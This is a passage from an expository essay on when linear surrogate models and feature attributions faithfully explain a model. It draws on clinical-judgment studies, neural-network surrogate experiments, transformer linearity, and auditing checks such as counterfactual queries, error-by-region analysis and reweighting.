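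Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scales, without using the true diagnoses. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for their models' predictions. Of the 29 models, 86% did better than the clinicians they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, 72% of the models still did better.

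The models were not especially faithful. On average they explained about 59% of the variance in a clinician's ratings. They could win because the other 41% was mostly useless for diagnosis, and an equation shows when this happens. The model's correlation with the truth minus the judge's is

G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

where

- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear model of the diagnoses
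- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of the judge
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained.

The term with G is what the model gains by discarding everything in the ratings that isn't linear. The term with C is what it loses because some of the discarded part was correct. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians and modelled the average. His figures give:

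| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gain | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Judge's correlation with diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's correlation with diagnosis | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the clinicians' judgments cancels out their individual moods, lapses and habits, so the model had less noise to remove. Anything it left out was more likely to be something the clinicians shared and got right, and the model did slightly worse than the average it was fitted to.

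### Why almost any weights work

Goldberg's result suggests that each linear model extracted the clinician's real policy from inconsistent ratings. Dawes tested that by comparing the models with weights that came from nobody. He and Bernard Corrigan gave every input the right sign, so that a higher value pointed towards a higher outcome, and drew the size of its weight at random. They did this 10,000 times for each of five studies. They also tried giving every standardised input the same weight. The correlations with the true outcome were:

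| What people predicted | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
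| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models with random weights did as well as or better than the models of the judges in three of the five studies, and almost as well for the psychiatric patients. So the success of a model of a judge is not evidence that the judge used the same weights. It mostly shows that the judge knew whether each input should raise or lower the prediction.

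Dawes's explanation is that linear models do well when every input has a *conditionally monotone* relationship with the output, meaning that a higher value of the input predicts a higher output whatever the other inputs are. A rising line usually fits a rising curve closely, as with the lender's model, where the linear fit had an R² of 0.92. Experts tend to pick inputs of this kind, and Dawes thinks that picking and coding them is what experts are good at. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

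The ellipses are the clearest case of a model that fits closely but describes the wrong process, because the experimenters had made up the true rule. Each ellipse had a size, a shape and a shade of grey, with values i, j and k, and was worth ij + jk + ik. Every term is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of i, j and k correlated with the true value at 0.97. The correlation is this high because the main effects account for most of the variance. If i, j and k are independent and uniform on [0, 1], functional ANOVA gives each main effect a variance of 1/12 and each pairwise interaction a variance of 1/144, so a linear fit has an R² of 36/39, or 0.92, which is a correlation of 0.96.

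Even when a decision really is a weighted sum, quite different weights can give similar results. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable. If X and Y correlate at r, the figure becomes

(4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r)

which is 0.93 for r = 0.5 and 0.98 for r = 0.8. Suppose one lender counts debt twice as heavily as missed payments and another does the reverse. If debt and missed payments correlate at 0.8, either lender's score predicts 95% of the variance in the other's. Least squares would still recover the right weights from enough noise-free outputs. But an analyst who took someone else's weights and checked only the correlation could get the lender's priorities backwards.

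Dawes knew of one published exception to Goldberg's result, a study of lending. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right for about 74% of the firms, and linear models of their judgements were right for about 72%. Of the officers, 77% were more accurate than their models. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which were very skewed, and reanalysed the data. This time, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. The officers' judgements were the same in both analyses, so the original result was partly due to poor scaling of the ratios.

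### A rule that the straight line missed

Linear models did so well on Meehl's patients that many psychologists concluded there were no useful patterns to find. Goldberg tested 65 non-linear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI. Only one was significantly related to what a linear model of the diagnosis left unexplained, no more than chance would produce. However, his figure for C was above zero, so the clinicians' departures from linearity were slightly better than random.

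Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found a rule that explains part of this. He sorted most of the scales into a psychotic group and a neurotic group and computed the *scatter* of each group, which is

√Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

where xₖ is a patient's score on one scale and x̄ is the patient's average over the group. Take two patients who differ on just two psychotic scales. One scores 60 and 60, the other 80 and 40. A sum with equal weights can't distinguish them, but the scatter over those two scales is 0 for the first patient and 28 for the second. At the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so an extreme score on one scale could mean more than middling scores on two.

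Ganzach fitted each model to one group of patients and tested it on another, using Meehl's 861 patients and 402 from a later collection. Adding the two scatters to the best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in Meehl's patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in the later ones. R² rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Some hospital staff knew the patients' MMPI scores when they made the diagnosis, so the pattern might have come from how they read the test rather than from the illness. But among the 300 patients diagnosed by staff who did not have the scores, both scatters still correlated with the diagnosis after allowing for the linear formula (0.12 for the psychotic scatter and −0.16 for the neurotic one).

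The clinicians seem to have used something like this rule. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Ganzach's earlier analysis, found that models that included scatter fitted their ratings better than linear models did. In the later article, he found that, among the 29 clinicians, those whose ratings depended more on psychotic scatter were also more accurate in the part of their ratings that no linear model could reproduce (correlation 0.57).

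The earlier researchers were right that linear models predict the diagnosis about as well as anything else, but they were wrong to infer that patterns don't matter. A gain of 2 points of R² may be negligible for prediction, but it is important for finding out whether clinicians respond to patterns. The scatter rule is also paramorphic, because a clinician who pays most attention to the highest score would produce much the same ratings without computing any scatter.

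### A surrogate that lost to its network

A trained neural network usually gives the same output for the same input, so a linear surrogate has no random inconsistency to remove. Goldberg's equation therefore predicts that the surrogate will generally do worse than the network if the network has learned anything useful that isn't linear. Eshbaugh (2025) tested this in *Faithful to What?* on a data set of medical insurance costs. He trained a small network to predict the costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs and an ordinary linear regression directly to the costs.

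| Model | R² against the network's outputs | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Direct linear regression | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that a stand-in can closely match a network without capturing what makes the network accurate. This is correct, but the 0.67 is surprisingly low and worth checking.

Direct regression has to beat the surrogate if both describe the same distribution of cases, because it is the best linear approximation to the costs. The size of the gap is the problem. Let y be the real cost, f the network, b the direct regression and g the surrogate, and measure squared errors as shares of the variance of y:

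1. The error of b is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the inputs. The surrogate's squared error is therefore the regression's squared error plus the mean squared gap between b and g. That gives 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11.
2. The best linear approximation to a difference is the difference of the best linear approximations. So b − g is the best linear approximation to the network's error, y − f.
3. The network's squared error is 0.13. If 0.11 of it is linear, only 0.02 is anything else.

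Adding the weighted sum b − g to the network's output would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, removing 85% of its error. The network is unlikely to have learned the difficult, curved part of the problem almost perfectly while missing a straight-line correction that large.

If a network has no linear error left, b and g are the same function, and the surrogate would have an R² of 0.78 against real costs. If the network's errors are also uncorrelated with its outputs, the surrogate's fidelity would be 0.78/0.87, or 0.90. Eshbaugh's fidelity of 0.92 is close to that, so the 0.67 is the unexpected figure.

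The gap is more likely to come from a difference in set-up than from random error or incomplete training. For example, the models may have been scored on different rows, or the surrogate may have been fitted on rows unlike the ones used to score it. Random error in the fitted weights is probably too small to explain the gap, since with ten coefficients and 1,000 rows it adds about 1% of the unexplained variance, or 0.002, to the regression's error. A network that stopped training too early could keep some linear error, but this wouldn't make medical costs 98% predictable. Repeating the comparison over many random splits of the data would show whether the gap is real.

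The argument doesn't depend on the 0.67 figure. Even if the surrogate matched direct regression at 0.78, it would lose the network's entire 0.09 advantage despite a fidelity of about 0.90. All of that advantage would lie in the tenth of the network's variance that the surrogate can't reproduce.

This also explains why the clinicians' models predicted better than the clinicians themselves, despite having much lower fidelity. In that idealised version of the insurance data, the network accounts for 0.09 of the 0.22 that direct regression leaves unexplained, or 41%, which makes C in Goldberg's notation √0.41 = 0.64. For the typical clinician C was 0.08, so the non-linear part of the ratings accounted for less than 1% of what the linear model of the diagnosis had missed. Whether a surrogate predicts better than its original depends on how useful the discarded part is for prediction, which R²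 doesn't measure.

### The same fidelity with opposite results

Eshbaugh's other experiment uses California house prices. He trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on other homes in that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors below are root mean squared errors against real prices, in the data's units.

| Homes | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
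|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matches the network about equally well for middle-income and high-income homes. However, it predicts prices much worse than the network for middle-income homes and somewhat better for high-income homes. No one could have predicted this change from fidelity alone.

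The surrogate is more accurate than the network among the richest homes only because the network's error grew more. The surrogate's own error is also larger there than in the middle range, so its advantage isn't a reason to trust it. Presumably the straight line happened to be less wrong than the network's curve beyond the training data.

Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity among the poorest homes to highly non-linear behaviour by the network. This may be right, but R² would also be low if the network gave these homes similar prices and the linear model missed those prices by no more than it does elsewhere. An R² of 0.65 is also not a close fit, since it leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. The housing results therefore support the claim that accuracy can change while fidelity stays constant better than the claim that highly faithful surrogates mislead.

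### Near-perfect linearity between layers

R² can also mislead when it is used to study the inside of a network instead of its outputs. Language models are built from a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers per word or word fragment into another. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's output from its input in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models. They centred the inputs and outputs, scaled each set to a total size of 1, found the best-fitting matrix, and subtracted its squared error from 1. The resulting score, which is R² for outputs that are lists instead of single numbers, was about 0.99.

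Most of that comes from how these networks are built. A layer doesn't replace its input. It computes an update and adds it to the input, which the network carries forward unchanged. Copying is perfectly linear, so a small update barely affects the score. Suppose the update's variance is 1% of the input's, and no linear map can predict any of the update. The score is then

1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

although everything the layer itself computed is non-linear. A "surrogate" that returned the layer's input unchanged would do just as well.

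Razzhigaev and colleagues recognised this. They found that the updates are small, and that linearity drops considerably when they subtract the input and fit only the update. They also found that removing the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, did little harm to performance. These tests are better evidence than the 0.99 score because they measure what the layers contribute. But they cover only the selected layers, some of which may have been dispensable because they did very little.

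They suggest, too, that a series of seemingly linear layers can add up to a non-linear result. If each layer were exactly linear, this would be impossible, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map. The non-linear behaviour has to come from the small part that each fit leaves out, which later layers can build on. (They also found occasional large errors on particular words, which an average like R² tends to hide.)

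*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measures one component of the update directly. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each word's numbers separately from those of other words. In GPT-2, an early language model with twelve layers, the R² of the best linear fit rose from 0.79 in the first block to 0.996 in the third, fell to 0.22 in the ninth, and rose again to 0.71 in the last. The average over the twelve blocks was 0.57, far below 0.99. A twelve-block Llama model had a similar average, 0.59, but its blocks were most linear at the two ends and in the fourth position, where R² was 0.98.

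The fitting method also mattered. When the researchers trained the linear map step by step, as people train neural networks, it needed about 50,000 steps to reach the R² that the exact least-squares formula gives at once. Stopping earlier would have made the blocks look less linear than they are. GPT-2 and Pythia were the same size and had the same kind of non-linear function in their blocks, but they differed in which blocks were nearly linear. A network's design doesn't determine where a linear description will work, so an analyst has to measure each block after training.

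## When does a linear surrogate hide what matters, and what would reveal it?

A linear surrogate fitted by least squares mainly captures whatever accounts for most of the variance in a model's outputs, but an auditor may care most about something that accounts for very little of it. The surrogate can therefore fit well and still omit a bias against one group or a dangerous response to one unusual input. The right check depends on the kind of omission, but most checks require only more queries or reexamining outputs the auditor has already recorded.

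### Effects that cancel

Suppose the lender's model adds 4 points to the estimated risk of married women and single men, and nothing to anyone else's. The four groups are equally common, and neither sex nor marital status is related to missed payments. Half of the women and half of the men get the extra points, so the surrogate's weight for sex is zero. Its weight for marital status is also zero. An auditor who read only the weights would report that the model does not use sex, although changing an applicant's sex always changes the output by 4 points.

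The surrogate's R² is 0.82 because its inputs include missed payments. If sex and marital status were the only inputs, R² would be 0 and nobody would trust the weights. Without the extra rule, R² would be 0.92, but an auditor who had never seen that figure might accept 0.82. Replacing the straight line for missed payments with a curve raises R² to 0.90, and adding a term for each pair of inputs raises it to 1. An interaction therefore accounts for the last tenth of the variance, and the pairwise terms show which two inputs produce it.

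Pairwise terms can miss effects that cancel among three or more inputs. If the extra points depend on whether an odd number of three conditions hold, and each condition holds independently half the time, every main effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. A more general check is to take real cases, change one input at a time, and average the absolute changes in output. For sex, the average signed change is 0, but the average absolute change is 4. The check takes one extra query per case for each yes/no input. Like Occlusion, it can miss inputs that substitute for one another.

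### Rare behaviour

Let f = x₁ for almost every application, where x₁ has a variance of 1. One combination of branch, product and broker adds 10 to the output, and it occurs once in 10,000 applications. The jump has a variance of 10² × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.01. A surrogate that ignores it has

R² = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

The analyst would seldom see that figure. About 90% of random test sets with 1,000 applications don't contain the combination, so the surrogate's R² on them is 1. Nearly all the others contain it once, which lowers R² to about 0.91.

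A list of the largest gaps between model and surrogate would show that application, since its gap is about 10 and the others are close to zero. But the list helps only if the sample includes the combination, and an analyst needs about 30,000 random applications for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 30,000 random applications produce no large gap, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications would produce one. That limit offers little reassurance if the model scores millions of applications, or if someone who knows the combination can submit it on purpose.

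Analysts therefore also test inputs that random sampling is unlikely to produce, such as extreme values, values on either side of a legal threshold, and combinations that a broker could profit from. This works best for people who know what to look for, like those who wrote the script that found all 24 of Liu and Yang's planted flaws.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "faithful surrogates", which must give the same output as the model for every input in a stated domain, rather than match it only on average. A faithful surrogate can't hide a rare jump, but a linear surrogate can be faithful only where the model itself is linear.

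### Errors by region

Some behaviour is uncommon but still frequent enough that it would appear in a sample. Suppose the lender's model adds 6 points for applicants who are both self-employed and under 25. If 20% of applicants are self-employed, 10% are under 25, and the two are independent of each other and of missed payments, the rule affects 2% of applicants and lowers the surrogate's R² only from 0.92 to 0.91.

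The surrogate spreads the 6 points thinly over everyone who meets either condition. It adds 0.6 for being self-employed and 1.2 for being under 25, which leaves these average gaps:

| Applicants | Share | Average gap, model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed and under 25 | 2% | +4.3 |
| Under 25 only | 8% | −1.1 |
| Self-employed only | 18% | −0.5 |
| Neither | 72% | +0.1 |

Analysts can expose the problem by averaging the gaps between the model's outputs and the surrogate's predictions separately for each group. The average has to keep the signs, because gaps that all point one way show that the model treats the group differently from what the surrogate's weights imply, while large gaps in both directions may only reflect a curved response. If analysts don't know which groups to compare, they can fit a small decision tree to the gaps and see where it splits.

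A local surrogate's fidelity can be measured within circles around the case it explains. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) does this for a LIME surrogate, keeping the surrogate fixed and varying the radius. On an artificial data set shaped like two interlocking crescents, fidelity was significantly worse close to the case than over a wider area. The surrogate had captured the overall trend but missed the part of the boundary that decided the case. A map of the test points, coloured by local fidelity, shows which cases have this problem.

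### Altered inputs unlike real ones

Local surrogates learn from altered copies, and a surrogate can match the model on those copies while telling real applicants almost nothing. Let x₁ be the income that an applicant states and x₂ the income on their tax record, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and let

f = 10(x₁ − x₂) + x₁x₂.

An analyst who draws the two incomes independently and uniformly gets the surrogate g = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with an R² of 0.998. But if every real applicant states their income correctly, then x₁ = x₂, and the surrogate returns 0 for everyone while the model returns x₁². If their incomes are spread evenly over the same range, the surrogate's R² on these applicants is −1.25.

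The surrogate's typical error has hardly changed. Its root mean squared error is 0.33 on the altered copies and 0.45 on real applicants. What changes is how much the model's outputs vary, because the copies are full of mismatched incomes that produce large outputs. The weights of 10 and −10 correctly describe the response to a mismatch, which a fraud investigator may want to know. They don't explain why one honest applicant has a higher score than another. (Correlated inputs cause trouble for coefficients in other ways too.)

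Researchers can check a linear surrogate by reporting its R² and typical error on both altered copies of the case and real cases near it, but they don't always do this. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures fidelity on altered copies, although it uses real nearby cases for one of its measures of stability. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, warns that altered copies may not represent the model's decision boundary near the case. Changing where the copies come from only partly solves this. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) points out that LocalSurrogate, which improves the sampling procedure, still alters inputs at random.

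*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) cites work showing that a developer can build a model whose explanations always look harmless.

### Changed conditions

A surrogate that matches a model on this year's real inputs may not match it on next year's. The lender's surrogate, 4x, was fitted to applicants with 0 to 4 missed payments. Suppose a recession brings applicants with 4 to 8, and the model's output still follows the curve 2 + x². The surrogate's R² on the new applicants is −0.33. A new linear fit to these applicants has a weight of 12 and an R² of 0.99, so a linear surrogate can still describe the model well if it is refitted.

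Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures inside small language models. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

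- keep only the few directions in which the numbers behind the attention weights vary most
- replace each list of those numbers with the nearest of a few typical lists
- make each position attend only to the single earlier position with the highest score.

None of these is a regression, but the first resembles least squares in that it keeps whatever accounts for most of the variance.

With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have expected the original to fail there. The third simplification was misleading in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than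 the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

They repeated the first simplification on four-layer networks trained to complete Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. However, agreement did not visibly fall on Java with deeper nesting than in training.

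These gaps may arise partly because the first two simplifications depend on a sample of training inputs, in which case a more varied sample might help. The third simplification uses no sample and still diverged, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that a feature may vary little in familiar cases and yet be essential in unfamiliar ones. The simplified version of the bracket network seemed to record whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was enough for the easier sequences. Linear surrogates can have both problems, because their weights depend on the sample, and including a feature that barely affects the outputs in that sample does little to reduce the squared error. The experiments covered only small networks and a narrow range of tasks, so they don't show how often such gaps occur in large networks.

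To check for it, an analyst needs inputs from the new conditions and the model's outputs for them, but not the real outcomes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a test that would also suit linear surrogates. It finds a *circuit*, a part of a network that supposedly performs a task, on one version of the task and scores it on another. It then compares this score with that of a circuit found on the second version. To allow for chance, it also measures how much a circuit's score varies when the researchers resample the same test set. For the lender, the old surrogate scores −0.33 and the new one 0.99. The same comparison would show whether any line could have done better on Eshbaugh's poorest homes, where fidelity fell to 0.29.

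A later paper, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), gives more reason for optimism about predicting behaviour in new conditions. It compared many networks trained on the same two tasks, one with brackets and one with English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which networks would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs, even where causal tests suggested that those patterns suppressed the hierarchical behaviour. This is compatible with the findings of Friedman and colleagues, who tested whether a simplified network could stand in for one particular original, while the later paper looked for a sign that correlates with behaviour across many networks.

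A surrogate that differs from its model can predict real outcomes better than the model does. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare a flexible model with its linear part. The model can be written as ℓ + g, where ℓ is the linear part and g is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs. ℓ is then the model's best linear approximation, and so its ideal linear surrogate. Lin and colleagues assume that when conditions change, the inputs keep the same distribution and ℓ still holds in the real world.

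Suppose that only a fraction t of the non-linear part still holds there. Apart from noise, the squared errors against real outcomes are

- (1 − t)² × Var(g) for the model
- t² × Var(g) for its linear part.

The linear part is more accurate than the model whenever t is below one half. At t = 0.4, its error is 0.16 Var(g), against 0.36 Var(g) for the model. Its fidelity to the model is the same as before, since neither the model nor the distribution of inputs has changed. So a loss of usefulness in the model's non-linear part can't be detected from fidelity, and checking for it requires collecting real outcomes.

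### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far are failures of particular surrogates. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove something more general about *feature attributions*, the weights that an explanation gives to the inputs of one case. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline.
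- **Linear:** the weights for the sum of two models are the sums of the weights for each.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

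The reason is easiest to see with one input. Here are two possible models of default risk:

| Missed payments | Model A: 2 + x² | Model B: 2 + 16x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 27 | 7 |

For an applicant with four missed payments, compared with a baseline of none, any complete method gives missed payments a weight of 18 − 2 = 16 in both models. Yet a fifth missed payment would raise model A's output by 9 points and lower model B's by 11.

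Any rule for turning the weight into a prediction will predict a rise with some probability q when the weight is 16. Its prediction is then correct for model A with probability q and for model B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who predicted without looking at the weight. Complete methods compare the case with a baseline that may be far from it, and a flexible model can reach the same output in many different ways.

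An input with a weight of zero can still affect the output. The model 18 − 4x + x², where x is the number of missed payments, outputs 18 for both zero and four missed payments, so the weight is 0, but a fifth missed payment raises the output by 5 points.

These worst-case results show that an inference from attributions fails for some possible models, but they don't show that trained networks usually resemble those models. They also address a different problem from the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how well one surrogate can fit on several neighbourhoods.

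The theorems do not rule out several uses of a linear surrogate. If the model is linear, the weights describe it correctly. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to an input, because that effect depends only on the model's behaviour at the case. For example, at four missed payments the gradient is 8 for model A and −8 for model B. A weight of 16 is also correct if an applicant wants to know how their output differs from what it would be with no missed payments.

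The theorems don't cover LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a particular total. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, LIME sometimes did better than the methods the theorems cover, but it isn't guaranteed to. A LIME surrogate that compares four missed payments with none would also give both models a weight of 16.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying the model directly. To find out how a fifth missed payment would affect the model's output, the auditor can submit an application with five missed payments. The researchers show that, once the question is fixed, running the model many times can do better than many more complex attribution methods. Repeated runs take little compute for a credit model but could take a lot for a large language model.

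*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' result on attribution failure depends on complex functions, and proves that linear attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features. In the earlier example, a combined score for sex and marital status could show the 4 points that separate weights hide.

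Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful local explanations exist for every case only if the model is simple. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex set. Complexity here is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. They prove that gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP isn't informative about decision trees. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have low gradients and low curvature, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow.

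On the lender's curve, the output at four missed payments is 18 and the slope there is 8. Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, the output at five could be anything. If the slope can't change by more than 2 per missed payment, the output at five must be between 25 and 27.

The slope of 8 shows what a very small change would do, so Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that local explanations without such guarantees give no tangible information about the function. But their results support giving readers a neighbourhood and a guaranteed maximum error within it along with a local surrogate's weights, which is much more informative than giving the weights alone. The guarantee has to come from a known property of the model, since a sample of inputs can miss the largest error.

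### Reweighting the inputs

A slope that depends heavily on where the inputs happen to lie is a poor summary of a model. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations II*, test for this by giving some rows more weight than others and refitting:

1. Choose a variable z, usually one of the inputs, and about nine centres spread over its range.
2. For each centre c, give every row the weight exp(−(z − c)²/2γ²), where γ is the standard deviation of z.
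3. Refit the regression with those weights, and plot the slope of interest against the centres.
4. Subtract the slope at the lowest centre from the slope at the highest, and repeat the whole procedure on resampled rows to see whether chance could explain the difference.

If the relationship is linear, the slope should be the same at every centre, because the weights change only how much each input value counts. For the lender's table, centres at 0, 2 and 4 missed payments give slopes of 2.5, 4.0 and 5.5, so the overall slope of 4 is not a stable property of the model.

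Reweighting by an input's own values reveals curvature, and reweighting by another input's values reveals interactions. In the example with sex and marital status, a surrogate fitted only to married applicants gives women a weight of +4 relative to men, and one fitted only to single applicants gives −4. These effects cancel when the two groups are fitted together.

Buja and colleagues applied the test to their data on homelessness in Los Angeles. The slope for vacant property was larger where ethnic minorities made up more of the population, rising by 5.2 from the lowest minority share to the highest, and smaller in richer areas. The overall slope for minority share was not statistically significant, but it hid a slope that was negative around a share of 20% and positive around 80%.

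The test is more conclusive for a surrogate than for real-world data because a model's outputs usually contain no noise. If the surrogate includes all of the model's inputs, any change in the slope beyond rounding error proves that the model isn't linear. Almost no models worth explaining are linear, so the useful result is how much the slope changes and whether it changes sign.

A stable slope proves much less, partly because the broad weights in this test average over rapid changes. For the earlier function x + 0.1 sin(100x), the fitted slope stays near 1 at every centre, although the function rises and falls steeply. The test also reweights by one input at a time, so it misses an effect that depends on whether an odd number of three conditions hold. One unusual application in 10,000 would barely change the plot. Buja and colleagues don't offer the test as a replacement for examining the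 errors.

### Queries and interventions

What an auditor can check depends on the access they have:

| Access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Recorded inputs and outputs | Largest gaps, errors by region, pairwise terms, reweighting |
| Queries to the model | Changing one input at a time, targeted inputs, fidelity on real and altered inputs, inputs from new conditions |
| Control over the network's internal values | Whether a particular component produces a particular effect |

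An outside auditor who has only a file of past scores can learn a lot about a model, although the file covers only the inputs that people submitted. Querying the model shows what it does with any input the auditor tries, but not which internal steps produced the output, because two different procedures can give the same output for every input.

To study those steps, researchers often replace part of a network with a more readable proxy, such as a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates the network's internal computations using features people can inspect separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from such a proxy is at first only a hypothesis about the original network. Researchers can test it by changing a feature the explanation relies on inside the original network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

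The test is especially important when researchers find nothing wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers a case where researchers find no sign of a mechanism for deception in a proxy. The original may still contain one, because it can compute the same output differently. Researchers can also make the opposite error, since a proxy may contain features that the original lacks.

Intervening inside a network can mislead researchers in the same way as altering its inputs. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the activity in the rest of the network and measure how well the output is preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit that scored better on the usual test was worse at reproducing the network's ordinary behaviour. The study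 attributes this to the altered setting in which the circuits are tested. Researchers who can intervene inside a network therefore still need to compare their explanation with the behaviour of the unaltered network.
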